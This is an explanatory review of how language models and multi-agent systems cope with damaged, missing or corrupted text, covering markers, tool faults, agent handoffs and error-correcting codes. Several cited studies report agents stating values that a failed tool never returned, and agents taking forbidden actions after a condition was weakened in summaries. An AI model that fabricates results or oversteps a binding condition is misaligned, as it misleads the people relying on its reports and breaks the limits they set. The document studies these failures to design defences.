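A marker such as "[missing]" turns a deletion into an erasure, so it should make a gap easier to notice. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and proposed code changes. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

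| Model | No marker | Ten underscores | "<missing line>" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

Markers helped all three models, and markers made of words helped more than underscores. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention has nothing to focus on where text is absent. This is plausible, but a marker also shows where to look in the original, which would help any reader. Because the models had the original, the test measures how well they locate a gap, but not how they would act on the damaged copy alone.

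There seems to be no published experiment that damages ordinary prompts at random, adds a marker to half of them and measures whether models ask more questions. The closest evidence comes from tests in which an AI agent calls another program (a tool) and gets back a faulty result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports how often agents stated values that the tool never returned. It gives these rates as ranges across four sets of instructions to the agent.

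| What the tool returned | Status shown | Agent invented a value |
|---|---|---|
| Value withheld for lack of permission | ok | 30–47% |
| Corrupted data | ok | 16–24% |
| Truncated data | ok | 4–11% |
| Empty result | ok | 5–8% |
| Server error or timeout | error | 0–1% |

A clear error message almost eliminated invented values, but a visible gap did not. Agents invented values most often when the tool withheld a value but returned an "ok" status, which may have influenced them more than the gap did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the status label, because the contents of the results also differed. Among the instructions tested, those that most firmly required a final answer led agents to invent values most often.

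*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) better isolates the effect of the returned text, because it introduced a fault at the same point in the same tool and changed only that text. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when they received an explicit denial. The difference was small for one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B.

The most useful marker may be one that states how much is missing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gives the example of an archive with 4,772 matching documents and a search tool that returns at most 20. The tool reports "Found 20 document(s)", so the agent cannot know that there are more. Adding the missing information to tool results reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points in three kinds of case. In a fourth, agents kept using document numbers as scan numbers even though labels identified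 the numbering system.

Someone has to know about a gap before they can mark it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that markers therefore can't be used when a model checks medical notes for omissions, since finding the gaps is the whole task. Network software can detect gaps because packets are numbered, and a missing number shows which packet hasn't arrived.

Markers could also make models too cautious. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain on many they could answer correctly. A model might likewise ask a needless question when "[missing]" replaces "the". Older models sometimes ignored markers. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024), a Mistral model tended to make up names and other details that the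 researchers had blacked out, and sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning about them.

### Should a model proceed or ask?

The argument for answering without asking first is that most damaged or vague requests have one sensible reading, and a model that questioned all of them would be slow and irritating. People might also stop reading its questions carefully. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore argue that models should abstain only when the missing information is critical. Gu and colleagues put more weight on the danger of unsupported answers, especially in medicine, where a patient may leave out a symptom or a drug.

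The two positions are compatible if the decision to ask depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the most likely reading is right, *W* the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and *A* the loss from asking. The average loss from proceeding without asking is (1 − *p*) × *W*, so asking is better when this is greater than *A*.

Suppose the quantity is missing from the depot order, a wrong shipment costs £200, and a question costs £5 in staff time and delay. Instead of asking, the model could book 150 units and tell the customer it assumed that number. Suppose also that reading this notice costs the customer £0.50, and that the customer catches 60% of wrong bookings in time to fix them for £10 each. A wrong assumption then costs an average of £86 (0.6 × £10 + 0.4 × £200), plus £0.50 for the notice.

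| Probability that 150 is right | Book silently | Book and state the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £20.00 | £9.10 | £5.00 |
| 97% | £6.00 | £3.08 | £5.00 |
| 99.9% | £0.20 | £0.59 | £5.00 |

Each option is the cheapest in one row. Even at 90%, booking silently costs four times as much as asking. But if a lorry is about to leave and waiting for a reply would cost £30, stating the assumption becomes the cheapest option at 90% as well.

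It also matters whether the possible readings lead to different actions. Even after noisy-channel inference, a model might be unable to tell whether the order said "not before noon" or "not before nine". If the lorry won't arrive until 2 p.m., both readings allow the delivery and the model has no reason to ask. It does have a reason to ask if it can't tell whether the order named the north or south depot, because the goods can go to only one of them.

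A rule for when to ask should also depend on how many prompts have gaps. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 orders have lost their quantity, that 150 is the right quantity 90% of the time, and that Qwen3-30B behaves as it did in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Their training would make it catch about five more of the ten gaps, saving £15 each, or £77 in total, but it would also query about 52 complete orders, costing £262. Their prompt would catch between four and five more gaps, saving £67, and cause about 12 needless questions, costing £59. The prompt would therefore roughly break even, while the training would lose money. If a wrong shipment cost £2,000, both would be well worth using.

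### A test that would separate the outcomes

Existing tests cover parts of the problem, but none both applies random damage and scores how the model's output describes it. Such a test could start with several hundred newly written orders containing random quantities, depots and days, so that no model could have memorised them. The tester would then make several versions of each order.

| Version | Example | Best response |
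|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Send 150 units to the north depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Book |
| Recoverable, unmarked | Send 150 units to north depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Book |
| Recoverable, marked | Send 150 units to [missing] north depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Book |
| Unrecoverable, unmarked | Send units to the north depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Ask, or state an assumption |
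| Unrecoverable, marked | Send [missing] units to the north depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Ask, or state an assumption |
| Undetectable, unmarked | Send 150 units to the north depot on Friday. | Book, since nothing looks wrong |
| Undetectable, marked | Send 150 units to the north depot on Friday [missing]. | Ask |

Comparing each marked version with the same version unmarked shows the effect of the marker. The recoverable versions show when a model asks for clarification it doesn't need. A marker could help most with the undetectable loss, because nothing else in the text indicates that something is missing.

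The score needs to cover both the booking and the message that comes with it. A correct booking counts as recovery only if the damaged text still determined the answer. If it didn't, a booking that doesn't mention the gap is a silent fill-in, even if the number matches the original. The tester can show this with two orders that differ only in quantity, say 150 and 340. Removing the quantity makes the two prompts identical, so no single booking can be right for both.

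To test whether a model is answering from memory, the tester could apply the same damage to well-known benchmark questions and to new ones of similar difficulty. Higher accuracy on the well-known questions after an unrecoverable loss would suggest memorisation. The tester could also give the model a list of past orders in which 150 appears 50%, 90% or 99% of the time, to see whether its responses include fewer clarifying questions as 150 becomes more likely to be correct.

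About 300 orders per version would be enough to measure a silent fill-in rate of 20% to within about 4.5 points, but scoring errors could shift the result by more than that. The model that judged responses for *AbstentionBench* was right 88% of the time when Kirichenko and colleagues checked a sample by hand. If a judge were wrong 12% of the time in each direction, a true rate of 20% would appear as 27%.

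Reading bookings from a form the model fills in would avoid much of this, but the form can influence the result. A required quantity field makes the model more likely to invent a number, and a box labelled "unclear" makes it more likely to abstain. The tester should run the orders both with a form and with free replies, then repeat the test on longer prompts with random bit errors and packet-sized gaps.

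## What happens when the damaged text is a message between AI agents?

A multi-agent system divides a task among several AI agents, each using a language model for one role, such as planning, searching or checking. The agents coordinate through messages. One agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, so damage to one message can spread to later ones.

Suppose the warehouse uses three agents. One reads the customer's order, one finds a lorry, and one makes the booking. If the first agent's message loses the words "but not before noon", the second agent may choose a morning lorry and pass that on in a fluent message of its own. The booking agent then receives the wrong delivery time, without any half-word that might have revealed the damage.

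*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studied faults in messages between AI agents in more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, all 2026 models, and worked in three layouts.

| Layout | How the work travels |
|---|---|
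| Sequential | A planner instructs a worker. The worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which reports to an agent that makes the final decision. |
| Hierarchical | A supervisor instructs a worker, then checks the worker's evidence and decides. |
| Flat | The same as sequential, but the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. |

### From network fault to failed task

Zhou and colleagues follow each fault through four stages. In the warehouse, a broken connection (the source) might cut off the end of a message, so the next agent reads an order with no time limit (the symptom). That agent plans a morning delivery (the consequence), and the lorry arrives too early (the outcome). The researchers recorded the stages separately because one stage doesn't determine the next.

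The researchers first introduced faults at the network level in 3,600 runs to see what reached the agents. In 36% of these runs, they recorded none of the symptoms they were tracking. A fixed delay produced a late message 58.3% of the time and a timeout 41.7% of the time, meaning the receiver stopped waiting. Packet loss, reset connections and temporary network splits also caused timeouts, so a timeout alone doesn't identify the fault behind it.

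There was no recorded case of an agent accepting text corrupted by a damaged packet, and most corrupted packets caused no symptoms, as checksums and retransmission are meant to ensure. Duplicated packets didn't become duplicated messages either, although software that retried a request did create duplicates.

### Faults placed directly in messages

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed or withheld messages just before the receiving agent read them. They either withheld the request to the worker or interfered with the evidence the worker handed off. That evidence could be incomplete, wrong, replaced with an old message, delivered too late or never delivered. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80.2% failed. The fault had a recorded effect on the agents' later work in 89.4% of the runs, though 1,457 of those still succeeded.

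The 80.2% failure rate includes runs with right answers, because some tasks also required the expected supporting evidence. In one forum task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted what was left. The final answer was still right, but the run counted as a failure. This standard is reasonable if someone needs to check the agents' work. Some of the tasks would have failed even without a fault.

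A failure was silent if nothing rejected the message or stopped the run when the fault occurred. This definition is broader than silent fill-in because it also covers agents that pass on incomplete information without inventing anything. About two-thirds of all failures (8,335) had complete detection records, and 20.7% of those were silent.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
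| Evidence partly missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence late or never arrived | 0% |

If a message never arrives, the run stalls or times out, but a message that has lost three fields can still look complete to the receiving agent.

The project page for AgentChaos, a 2026 tool that interferes with the replies agents receive from their language models, reports a similar pattern. Systems usually detected server errors and timeouts and retried. Cut-off replies looked like valid output and did the most harm, and attempts to diagnose them were right only 4.3% of the time. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults where agents send and receive messages and labels each fault in the record of the run. This could help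 developers learn to recognise such failures.

The most harmful kind of damage also depends on the task. In the flat layout, changed evidence caused failure in 99.6% of the shopping runs studied by Zhou and colleagues, but only 3.1% of the software-repair runs. Partly missing evidence caused failure in 53.0% of the shopping runs and 100% of the software-repair runs. The software-repair tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so losing part of it was enough to cause failure.

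### Why a second path helped more than a different model

With faults present, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In the flat layout, the deciding agent still had its own copy of the evidence if the verifier never received it. Switching to the flat layout from either of the others raised success by about 66 percentage points when the handoff went missing and by about 42 points when its content was wrong.

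The second path made less than one point of difference when the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence. A worker that never receives the request has nothing to send along either path, and one that receives a wrong stock figure sends the same wrong figure along both.

In the website-administration tasks, the effect of losing a message depended heavily on when it was lost. The table gives DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate after a loss, counting only tasks that it completed when no message was lost.

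| Message that never arrived | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Result from the website | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Worker's evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Agents could often recover from a missing website result because they were still using the site. Of 110 such runs with the sequential and hierarchical layouts, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no further table, and all of them failed. By the time the worker handed over its evidence, the agents had made their last request to the site.

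The gap between 53% and 3% therefore depends on which faults were tested. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the evidence handoff, where the flat layout has a spare path, and the experiment always left the spare copy intact. A real network could damage both copies. If each path independently loses 10% of messages, both copies are lost only 1% of the time, but if both paths share a failing link, the second path may provide very little extra protection.

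Across 1,408 matched cases, changing the model turned 0.2% to 4.5% of failures into successes, while switching to the flat layout did so for 19.3% to 27.0%. Even a much better model can't read evidence that never arrived, though it might be better at noticing that part of a message is missing. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so their results leave that possibility open.

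The flat layout also did little to reduce silent failures. In a matched set of runs, the overall failure rate was 94.6% with the sequential layout and 32.1% with the flat layout, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. More than half of the flat layout's failures were therefore silent.

Other studies also find that how information can travel between agents matters a great deal. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from messages in existing agent systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Camel, in which two agents take turns, still solved about 67% of the tasks it could normally solve. MetaGPT solved more than 90%, because its agents could look up the missing details in a shared store of messages. MetaGPT also solved more than 93% when messages were duplicated, sent in circles or sent to the wrong agents, because its software filtered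 out most of these messages.

GPT-5, the stronger model, reduced the harm from some faults. When Jia and colleagues put false statements into MetaGPT's messages, the system kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. But when they altered a checking agent's instructions in a third system, Table-Critic, to make the agent trust another one unconditionally, the system kept only 6.3% of its successes with GPT-5, compared with 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction more faithfully, so a damaged instruction can do more harm when the model is better at following instructions.

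In the AgentChaos tests, MapCoder, which passes work down a single pipeline, lost 46 to 49 points on a coding benchmark with each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Three other multi-agent systems lost 15 to 24 points. The figures on the project page put MapCoder last with every model, but the order of the other three varies, contrary to the page's claim that the ranking was identical for every model.

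A system with many agents is still vulnerable to an error that reaches all of them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into six multi-agent workflows running on Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the input all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that a hierarchical structure lost the least performance, 5.5%, against 10.5% and 23.7% for two others. This seems to conflict with the hierarchical layout's poor score in the test by Zhou and colleagues, but the two hierarchies had quite different designs. In the resilience study, the agents themselves made mistakes, and the hierarchy had one agent above two others that exchanged messages, so they had a chance to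 correct each other. The hierarchy tested by Zhou and colleagues had one worker and one route for its evidence.

### Errors that look right

A second source of evidence helps only if the agent relies on it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents enough evidence to answer questions alone, then added a message from another agent. The messages changed 297 of 2,667 answers (11.1%) from right to wrong, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers examined, the receiving agent had copied the sender's specific mistake. Telling the agent to put its own evidence first did not help. The senders had made these mistakes themselves, but a wrong number looks the same to the receiver whether it came from a bad calculation or a flipped bit.

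Agents have the same difficulty with tools. In *ChaosLLM* (2025), Iannillo tested GPT-4, a smaller version of it and o3 on five simple tasks using tools such as a calculator. When a tool returned obvious nonsense, the agents still answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs, often by ignoring the tool and doing the work themselves. When the tool's number was slightly off or one character of its text had changed, they gave a wrong answer without warning in 24 of 45 runs (the figure in the results table; it is 26 in the text). In the currency task, such a fault could turn $165 into $168. Slow tools did no harm, but a tool that never replied caused a timeout in 28 of 45 runs.

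The models are old and the tasks very easy, but newer work suggests the same thing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents retried a faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs where the fault occurred, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. Agents retried more often after a refusal too clear to mistake for data. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a tool for testing agents by randomly replacing characters and words in the results they receive. Its main conclusion is its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

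### When an agent weakens a condition

Agents can also damage a message by summarising it. After two summaries, "not before noon" might become "afternoon preferred", which still mentions the time but no longer forbids a morning delivery. Sun, Wang and colleagues studied this kind of change in office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026). One agent correctly noted that a condition blocked an action, such as sending a document before a security review. Another model call rewrote the note, and a final agent acted on the rewritten version without seeing the full policy.

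When the note passed between agents explicitly repeated the condition, the final agent never took the forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of notes no longer treated the condition as binding, and the agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that left the decision to somebody else weakened the condition less often (76.7%) but led to the forbidden action more often (60.8%). Sun and colleagues designed these rewrites to make the condition more likely to be weakened, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary handoffs.

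Restoring the full condition in a set of damaged notes and replaying them cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the final agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the notes were still damaged, so another agent that read them without that instruction could still take a forbidden action.

### Protecting the messages

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends missing requests and ignores duplicates. Evidence protection checks that the required evidence is present and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Of 106 failures without protection, execution protection fixed 67.9% and evidence protection fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Using both raised success to 100% under all five faults tested, including partly missing evidence, where it had been 55.6%.

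In a follow-up on forum tasks, protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was partly missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was wrong. The agents did no better than 77.8% without any fault, so protection removed all the measurable harm from the damage.

Evidence protection was useful even where it didn't change the outcome. In one set of flat-layout runs, every task succeeded despite the faults, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. Protection eliminated those errors. It also added little overhead when nothing was wrong, because fetching evidence again only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two web requests per normal run, or 13% to 15% of the total.

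Fetching again works only if the new copy arrives undamaged. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded as the researchers applied the same fault to more of the messages.

| Messages affected | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and later recovery messages | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
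| Every path for the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resending corrupted evidence only repeated the error, so the agents needed a new result from the original source, delivered over an undamaged route. In the last row, the agents carried out the requested action on the website every time, but the runs still failed because no trustworthy evidence of the action reached the final decision.

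## What prevents or repairs the damage?

The most reliable way to repair a damaged prompt is to fetch the original again, because this involves no guessing. But the receiving program first has to detect the damage. If the depot order stops after "Friday", it still reads as complete. The program can detect the loss if the sender also stated the length, because only 43 of the original 65 characters arrived.

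### Checking the text and sending it again

A length check misses substitutions, so senders also use checksums. Adding up the character codes would expose a change from 150 to 350 but not to 510 or 240, so better checksums also depend on each character's position. In a common kind, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special arithmetic, and sends the remainder along with the message. A 32-bit remainder misses random damage only about once in four billion cases.

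Networks already check packets in transit, but they don't check the text before it is sent or after it arrives. An extra checksum is therefore most useful if the software that creates the order calculates it and the program that calls the model verifies it just before the tokenizer runs. The checksum then covers every buffer, cache and queue in between. It adds four bytes, which is 6% of the depot order or 0.8% of a 500-character prompt. The program has to verify the text before reformatting it, because even a harmless change to a quotation mark would make the check fail.

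Resending requires much less data when the prompt is split into small blocks. At one bit error per 1,000 bits, a sender would have to transmit a 500-character prompt about 55 times, on average, to get one intact copy through. If the sender splits it into 50 blocks of ten characters and resends only the damaged ones, each block needs 1.08 transmissions on average, ignoring the space for the checksums.

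A checksum shows only that the text hasn't changed since the sender calculated the checksum. If a customer typed 510 instead of 150, or a scanner misread the number, the wrong text will still pass. An order will also pass if an agent dropped "but not before noon" while summarising it. Resending fails if the sender has discarded the original or has only a corrupted copy, and it is impossible on a one-way link.

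### Adding spare bits

Error-correcting codes let the receiver repair some damage without asking for another copy. The simplest one sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value, reading 101 as 1. At one error per 1,000 bits, this raises the share of 500-character prompts that arrive intact from 2% to 99%, but it triples the data sent.

More efficient codes use parity checks. A parity check covers a group of bits that the sender arranges to contain an even number of 1s, so one flipped bit makes the check fail. A Hamming code adds three check bits to every four message bits. Each of the seven bits belongs to a different combination of the three checks, so the pattern of failed checks identifies any single flipped bit. If two bits flip, the pattern points to a bit that didn't flip.

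Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which 5G phones use, have hundreds of checks that each cover only a few bits. The decoder estimates a probability for each bit from the received signal, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to fit the checks. If there are too many errors, it gets stuck, and the text comes out with some wrong characters. Three systems from 2026 use a language model to help at this point. All the results below come from simulations, and none of the three papers tests how a chatbot or agent responds to the repaired text.

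### Combining the signal with the context

*CL-SEC* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from the signal and the surrounding words. The sender removes spaces and punctuation and puts the length of every word in a header. For each position, the receiver uses the decoder's bit probabilities to calculate how likely each vocabulary word of the right length is. It keeps the high-confidence words and blanks out the rest. The language model mmBERT, which predicts blanked words from the text on both sides, then assigns a second probability to each candidate. The receiver multiplies the two probabilities and picks the word with the highest result.

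Suppose the signal favours "north" over "south" by 80% to 20%, but the model favours "south" by 70% to 30% because most orders go to the south depot. Multiplying gives 0.24 for "north" and 0.14 for "south", so the receiver picks "north" with 63% confidence. Using the model alone, it would have wrongly picked "south".

The simulations covered 7,500 transmissions of articles and emails at each noise level. With the signal about 1.6 times as strong as the noise (2 decibels), the method cut bit errors 157-fold with one code and 139-fold with an LDPC code. Much of this gain is possible without a language model. At 1.5 decibels, requiring every word to be a real one of the right length cut errors about tenfold. At 1 decibel, using mmBERT alone to replace the doubtful words removed only about 1% of the remaining errors, while combining it with the signal cut them by factors of 9 and 5.5. On a simulated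 radio link of varying strength, the method lowered the share of wrong words from 59% to 40%, which is still far too many for an order.

CL-SEC is designed to restore the exact words, but the sender strips the punctuation, and another model, Qwen3-4B, predicts it at the end. In the paper's example, Qwen3-4B joins two sentences with a comma and changes "It" to "it". A rival system that transmits punctuation scored slightly higher once the signal was fairly strong. If the sender also strips decimal points, "1.50" and "150" become identical before transmission. A product code that isn't in the system's vocabulary would apparently come out as some other word even if every bit arrived correctly.

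### Repairing one segment at a time

A long code corrects errors better than a short one, but when it fails, it can garble the whole sentence and leave a language model with no context for repairing it. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Error Correction and Decoding for Short Block Codes*, therefore divided each sentence into short segments and encoded them separately. They trained BART, a 2019 language model, to rebuild failed segments from the intact ones.

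In one example, the beginning of "A lady in a blue shirt and hat" arrives as gibberish, and BART reconstructs the sentence as "A girl in a blue shirt and hat". The result is fluent, so the text alone doesn't reveal the mistake. To catch such errors, the receiver encodes the reconstructed segment as the sender would have and compares it with the received signal. If the match is poor, BART generates 20 alternatives. The receiver encodes each one and keeps the closest match, giving more weight to the parts of the signal that arrived clearly.

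How often BART rebuilt a segment correctly, before this extra search, depended heavily on the size of the gap and the number of gaps.

| Characters per segment | One segment failed | Two failed | Three failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.8% | 82.7% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 52.5% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 22.7% | 25.0% | Not reported |

The search can restore the exact words only if they are among the 20 candidates. That is plausible for the picture captions in this test, but a missing three-digit quantity has up to 1,000 possible values. The method is also most useful on poor links. When the signal was stronger, one long code usually restored more sentences exactly.

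If no candidate fits well enough, the receiver requests extra check bits for the segments with the lowest confidence scores. It doesn't use checksums to choose the segments because they would add too much data. An 8-bit checksum is half the length of a 16-bit segment, while a 16-bit checksum is only 3.1% of the length of a 512-bit message. In tests with eight-character segments, choosing them by confidence worked as well as choosing them at random did with a signal 1.1 decibels stronger. With two-character segments, the advantage was only 0.2 decibels.

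At the worst noise level tested, this system scored 99.4 out of 100 for overlap with the original text with the shortest segments. Overlap is a better measure for captions than for orders, because an error that changed 150 to 350 would barely lower the score.

### Verifying a correction before using it

*LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (Park, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step procedure that uses parity checks to test what a language model proposes.

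1. The decoder runs for up to 50 rounds. If some checks still fail, it turns its best estimate into text.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, corrects the text. Its instructions forbid adding or removing characters, but it often does so anyway, so a program lines up the two versions to match each correction with the right bits.
3. The receiver applies all the corrections together and counts the failed checks. If there are at most ten more failures than before, out of about 650 checks, it accepts them all. Otherwise it drops the correction that causes the most failures and counts again.
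4. The accepted corrections adjust the decoder's starting probabilities, and it runs for up to 50 more rounds.

The third step allows a few extra failed checks because two wrong bits in the same check cancel out. Correcting only one of them makes that check fail, so a strict rule would reject some good corrections.

The fourth step also limits the model's influence. A correction affects only bits the decoder left uncertain, and it multiplies the odds of the proposed value by about 20. Strong evidence from the signal or the checks can still outweigh it.

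In the paper's example, "our interests" arrives as "omy Y.tarests" and the model proposes "my interests". The checks support the letters "i", "n" and "e" in the second word but not the change to "my". With those three letters in place, the decoder recovers the "u" and "r" of "our" by itself. Across the results, the decoder's second run fixed 4.2 other bits for every bit that the accepted corrections fixed directly.

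At 2 decibels, the method cut bit errors by 73%, while giving the ordinary decoder 100 rounds cut them by 21%. Verification mattered most when the text was badly damaged. At 1 decibel, errors fell by 44% with verification and by 20% without it. When the receiver verified the corrections, 88% to 98% of the bits that received a correction and changed in the second run went from wrong to right. Without verification, this fell to 61% at 1 decibel.

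Parity checks guard against plausible but invented text much better than asking the model how confident it is, since a model can be confident and wrong. A language model can't infer the quantity in the depot order from context, but the sender calculated the parity bits from the real quantity, so they contain evidence about it. The system tries to restore the exact bits. If any checks still fail at the end, they reveal that the text is damaged, and the receiver can request it again.

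Ordinary software could use the same idea with a checksum. If the order arrives as "Send 1_0 units" with its 32-bit checksum intact, a program can try all ten digits and keep the one that matches. Even if a character is missing and nothing marks the gap, there are only 6,111 possible originals to try, and the chance that any wrong one matches is roughly one in 700,000. For a longer gap, a language model could propose wordings and the program could reject those that don't match the checksum, which are certainly wrong even if they sound natural.

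### Spreading text across packets

Interleaving the words can reduce the damage when whole packets are lost. Suppose a warehouse sends three six-word orders in three packets. With one order per packet, losing the second packet removes the second order and leaves the others intact. With interleaving, packet 1 carries the first and fourth words of each order, packet 2 the second and fifth, and packet 3 the third and sixth, so losing packet 2 removes two words from each order instead of one whole order.

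| Original order | If packet 2 is lost | If packet 3 is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Send 150 units to north depot | Send ___ units to ___ depot | Send 150 ___ to north ___ |
| Collect 40 crates from south depot | Collect ___ crates from ___ depot | Collect 40 ___ from south ___ |
| Hold 75 pallets until Monday noon | Hold ___ pallets until ___ noon | Hold 75 ___ until Monday ___ |

Losing packet 3 does fairly little harm, but losing packet 2 removes every quantity and makes all three orders unusable. With orders like these, it would be better to lose one whole order. Interleaving is more useful for long descriptive passages, where the model can infer most missing words from their neighbours.

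To protect three packets, the sender can add a fourth, with its bits set so that each bit position has an even number of 1s across the four packets. If any one packet is lost, the receiver can calculate its contents exactly from the other three instead of guessing. If each packet has an independent 10% chance of being lost, this raises the chance of receiving or rebuilding all three original packets from 73% to 95%, while sending a third more data. If a burst removes two of the four packets, the receiver can't rebuild the missing data this way.

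*Token Encoding for Semantic Recovery* (Hu, Wang and Li, 2026) describes TOKCODE, a system that also changes the wording before sending it. TOKCODE sends a description of a picture over a very poor link, and an image generator at the other end draws the picture. A specially trained version of Qwen3-8B first rewrites the description, dropping minor words and repeating important ones without using more tokens. For example, a sentence about a happy lady dancing in a colourful dress becomes a string that starts "happy happy happy lady lady". The sender then distributes the tokens across ten packets.

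When two to five of the ten packets arrived, the pictures were 14% to 22% more similar to the originals than those from the best receiver-only method. Asking Llama 3 8B or the ordinary Qwen3-8B to complete the damaged description produced pictures less similar to the originals than leaving it alone did. In one case, both models turned the colourful dress yellow, left out the dancing and added a smile.

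TOKCODE preserves the general meaning but not the wording, and its repetition leaves less room for detail. When eight or more packets arrived, it could do worse than sending the original description. It would be a bad choice for the depot order, because dropping "not" to make room for another "noon" would reverse the condition.

A milder form of repetition suits exact instructions better. A customer could order "150 (one hundred and fifty) units", writing the quantity in both figures and words, as people do on cheques. If the figure changes to 350, the two versions disagree, which gives the model a reason to ask. Writing the quantity twice can also expose the customer's own typing mistakes, which a checksum cannot do.

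### Cleaning the prompt

If the only copy of a prompt is damaged, the remaining options are to correct it or use a model that can handle the damage. A spell-checker is the simplest tool, but it can make things worse. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested one that treats each word separately and picks the most common dictionary word within two edits.

They compared it with their own two-stage method. In the first stage, GPT-4o receives pairs of damaged and clean questions and writes an instruction for correcting such damage. The answering model follows this instruction to rewrite each question. In the second stage, the answering model solves the rewritten question using another instruction written by GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5-turbo answered correctly when some words had shuffled or changed letters.

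| Questions | Undamaged | Damaged | Spell-checker | Two-stage prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-equation arithmetic | 95.7 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 90.5 | 87.0 | 92.1 | 95.0 |
| Common sense | 77.6 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 71.3 |

On multi-step arithmetic, the model scored higher with the two-stage method than it did on undamaged questions, so the method must do more than repair the text. The second instruction probably helps the model solve the problems. But on single-equation arithmetic, correction alone accounted for most of the gain, raising the score to 94.7%. Telling the model to correct and answer in one step lowered the score to 83.7%, worse than with no help.

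The two-stage method used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens as asking the question directly, and newer models gained much less from it. On about 250 harder maths questions with the same kind of damage, GPT-4o answered six more correctly with the method, o1-mini five more, and o3-mini one fewer. Chance could explain differences this small. The test also provides little evidence about missing content, because Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o to create the damage and told it to keep every question answerable.

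Self-denoising also uses a model to restore a damaged prompt, with a fixed instruction and a few examples. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025). They searched for harmful changes to the instructions for three classification tasks but left the texts to be classified unchanged. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy.

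| Remedy | Character edits | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Self-denoising, up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising, repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Swapping in more predictable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

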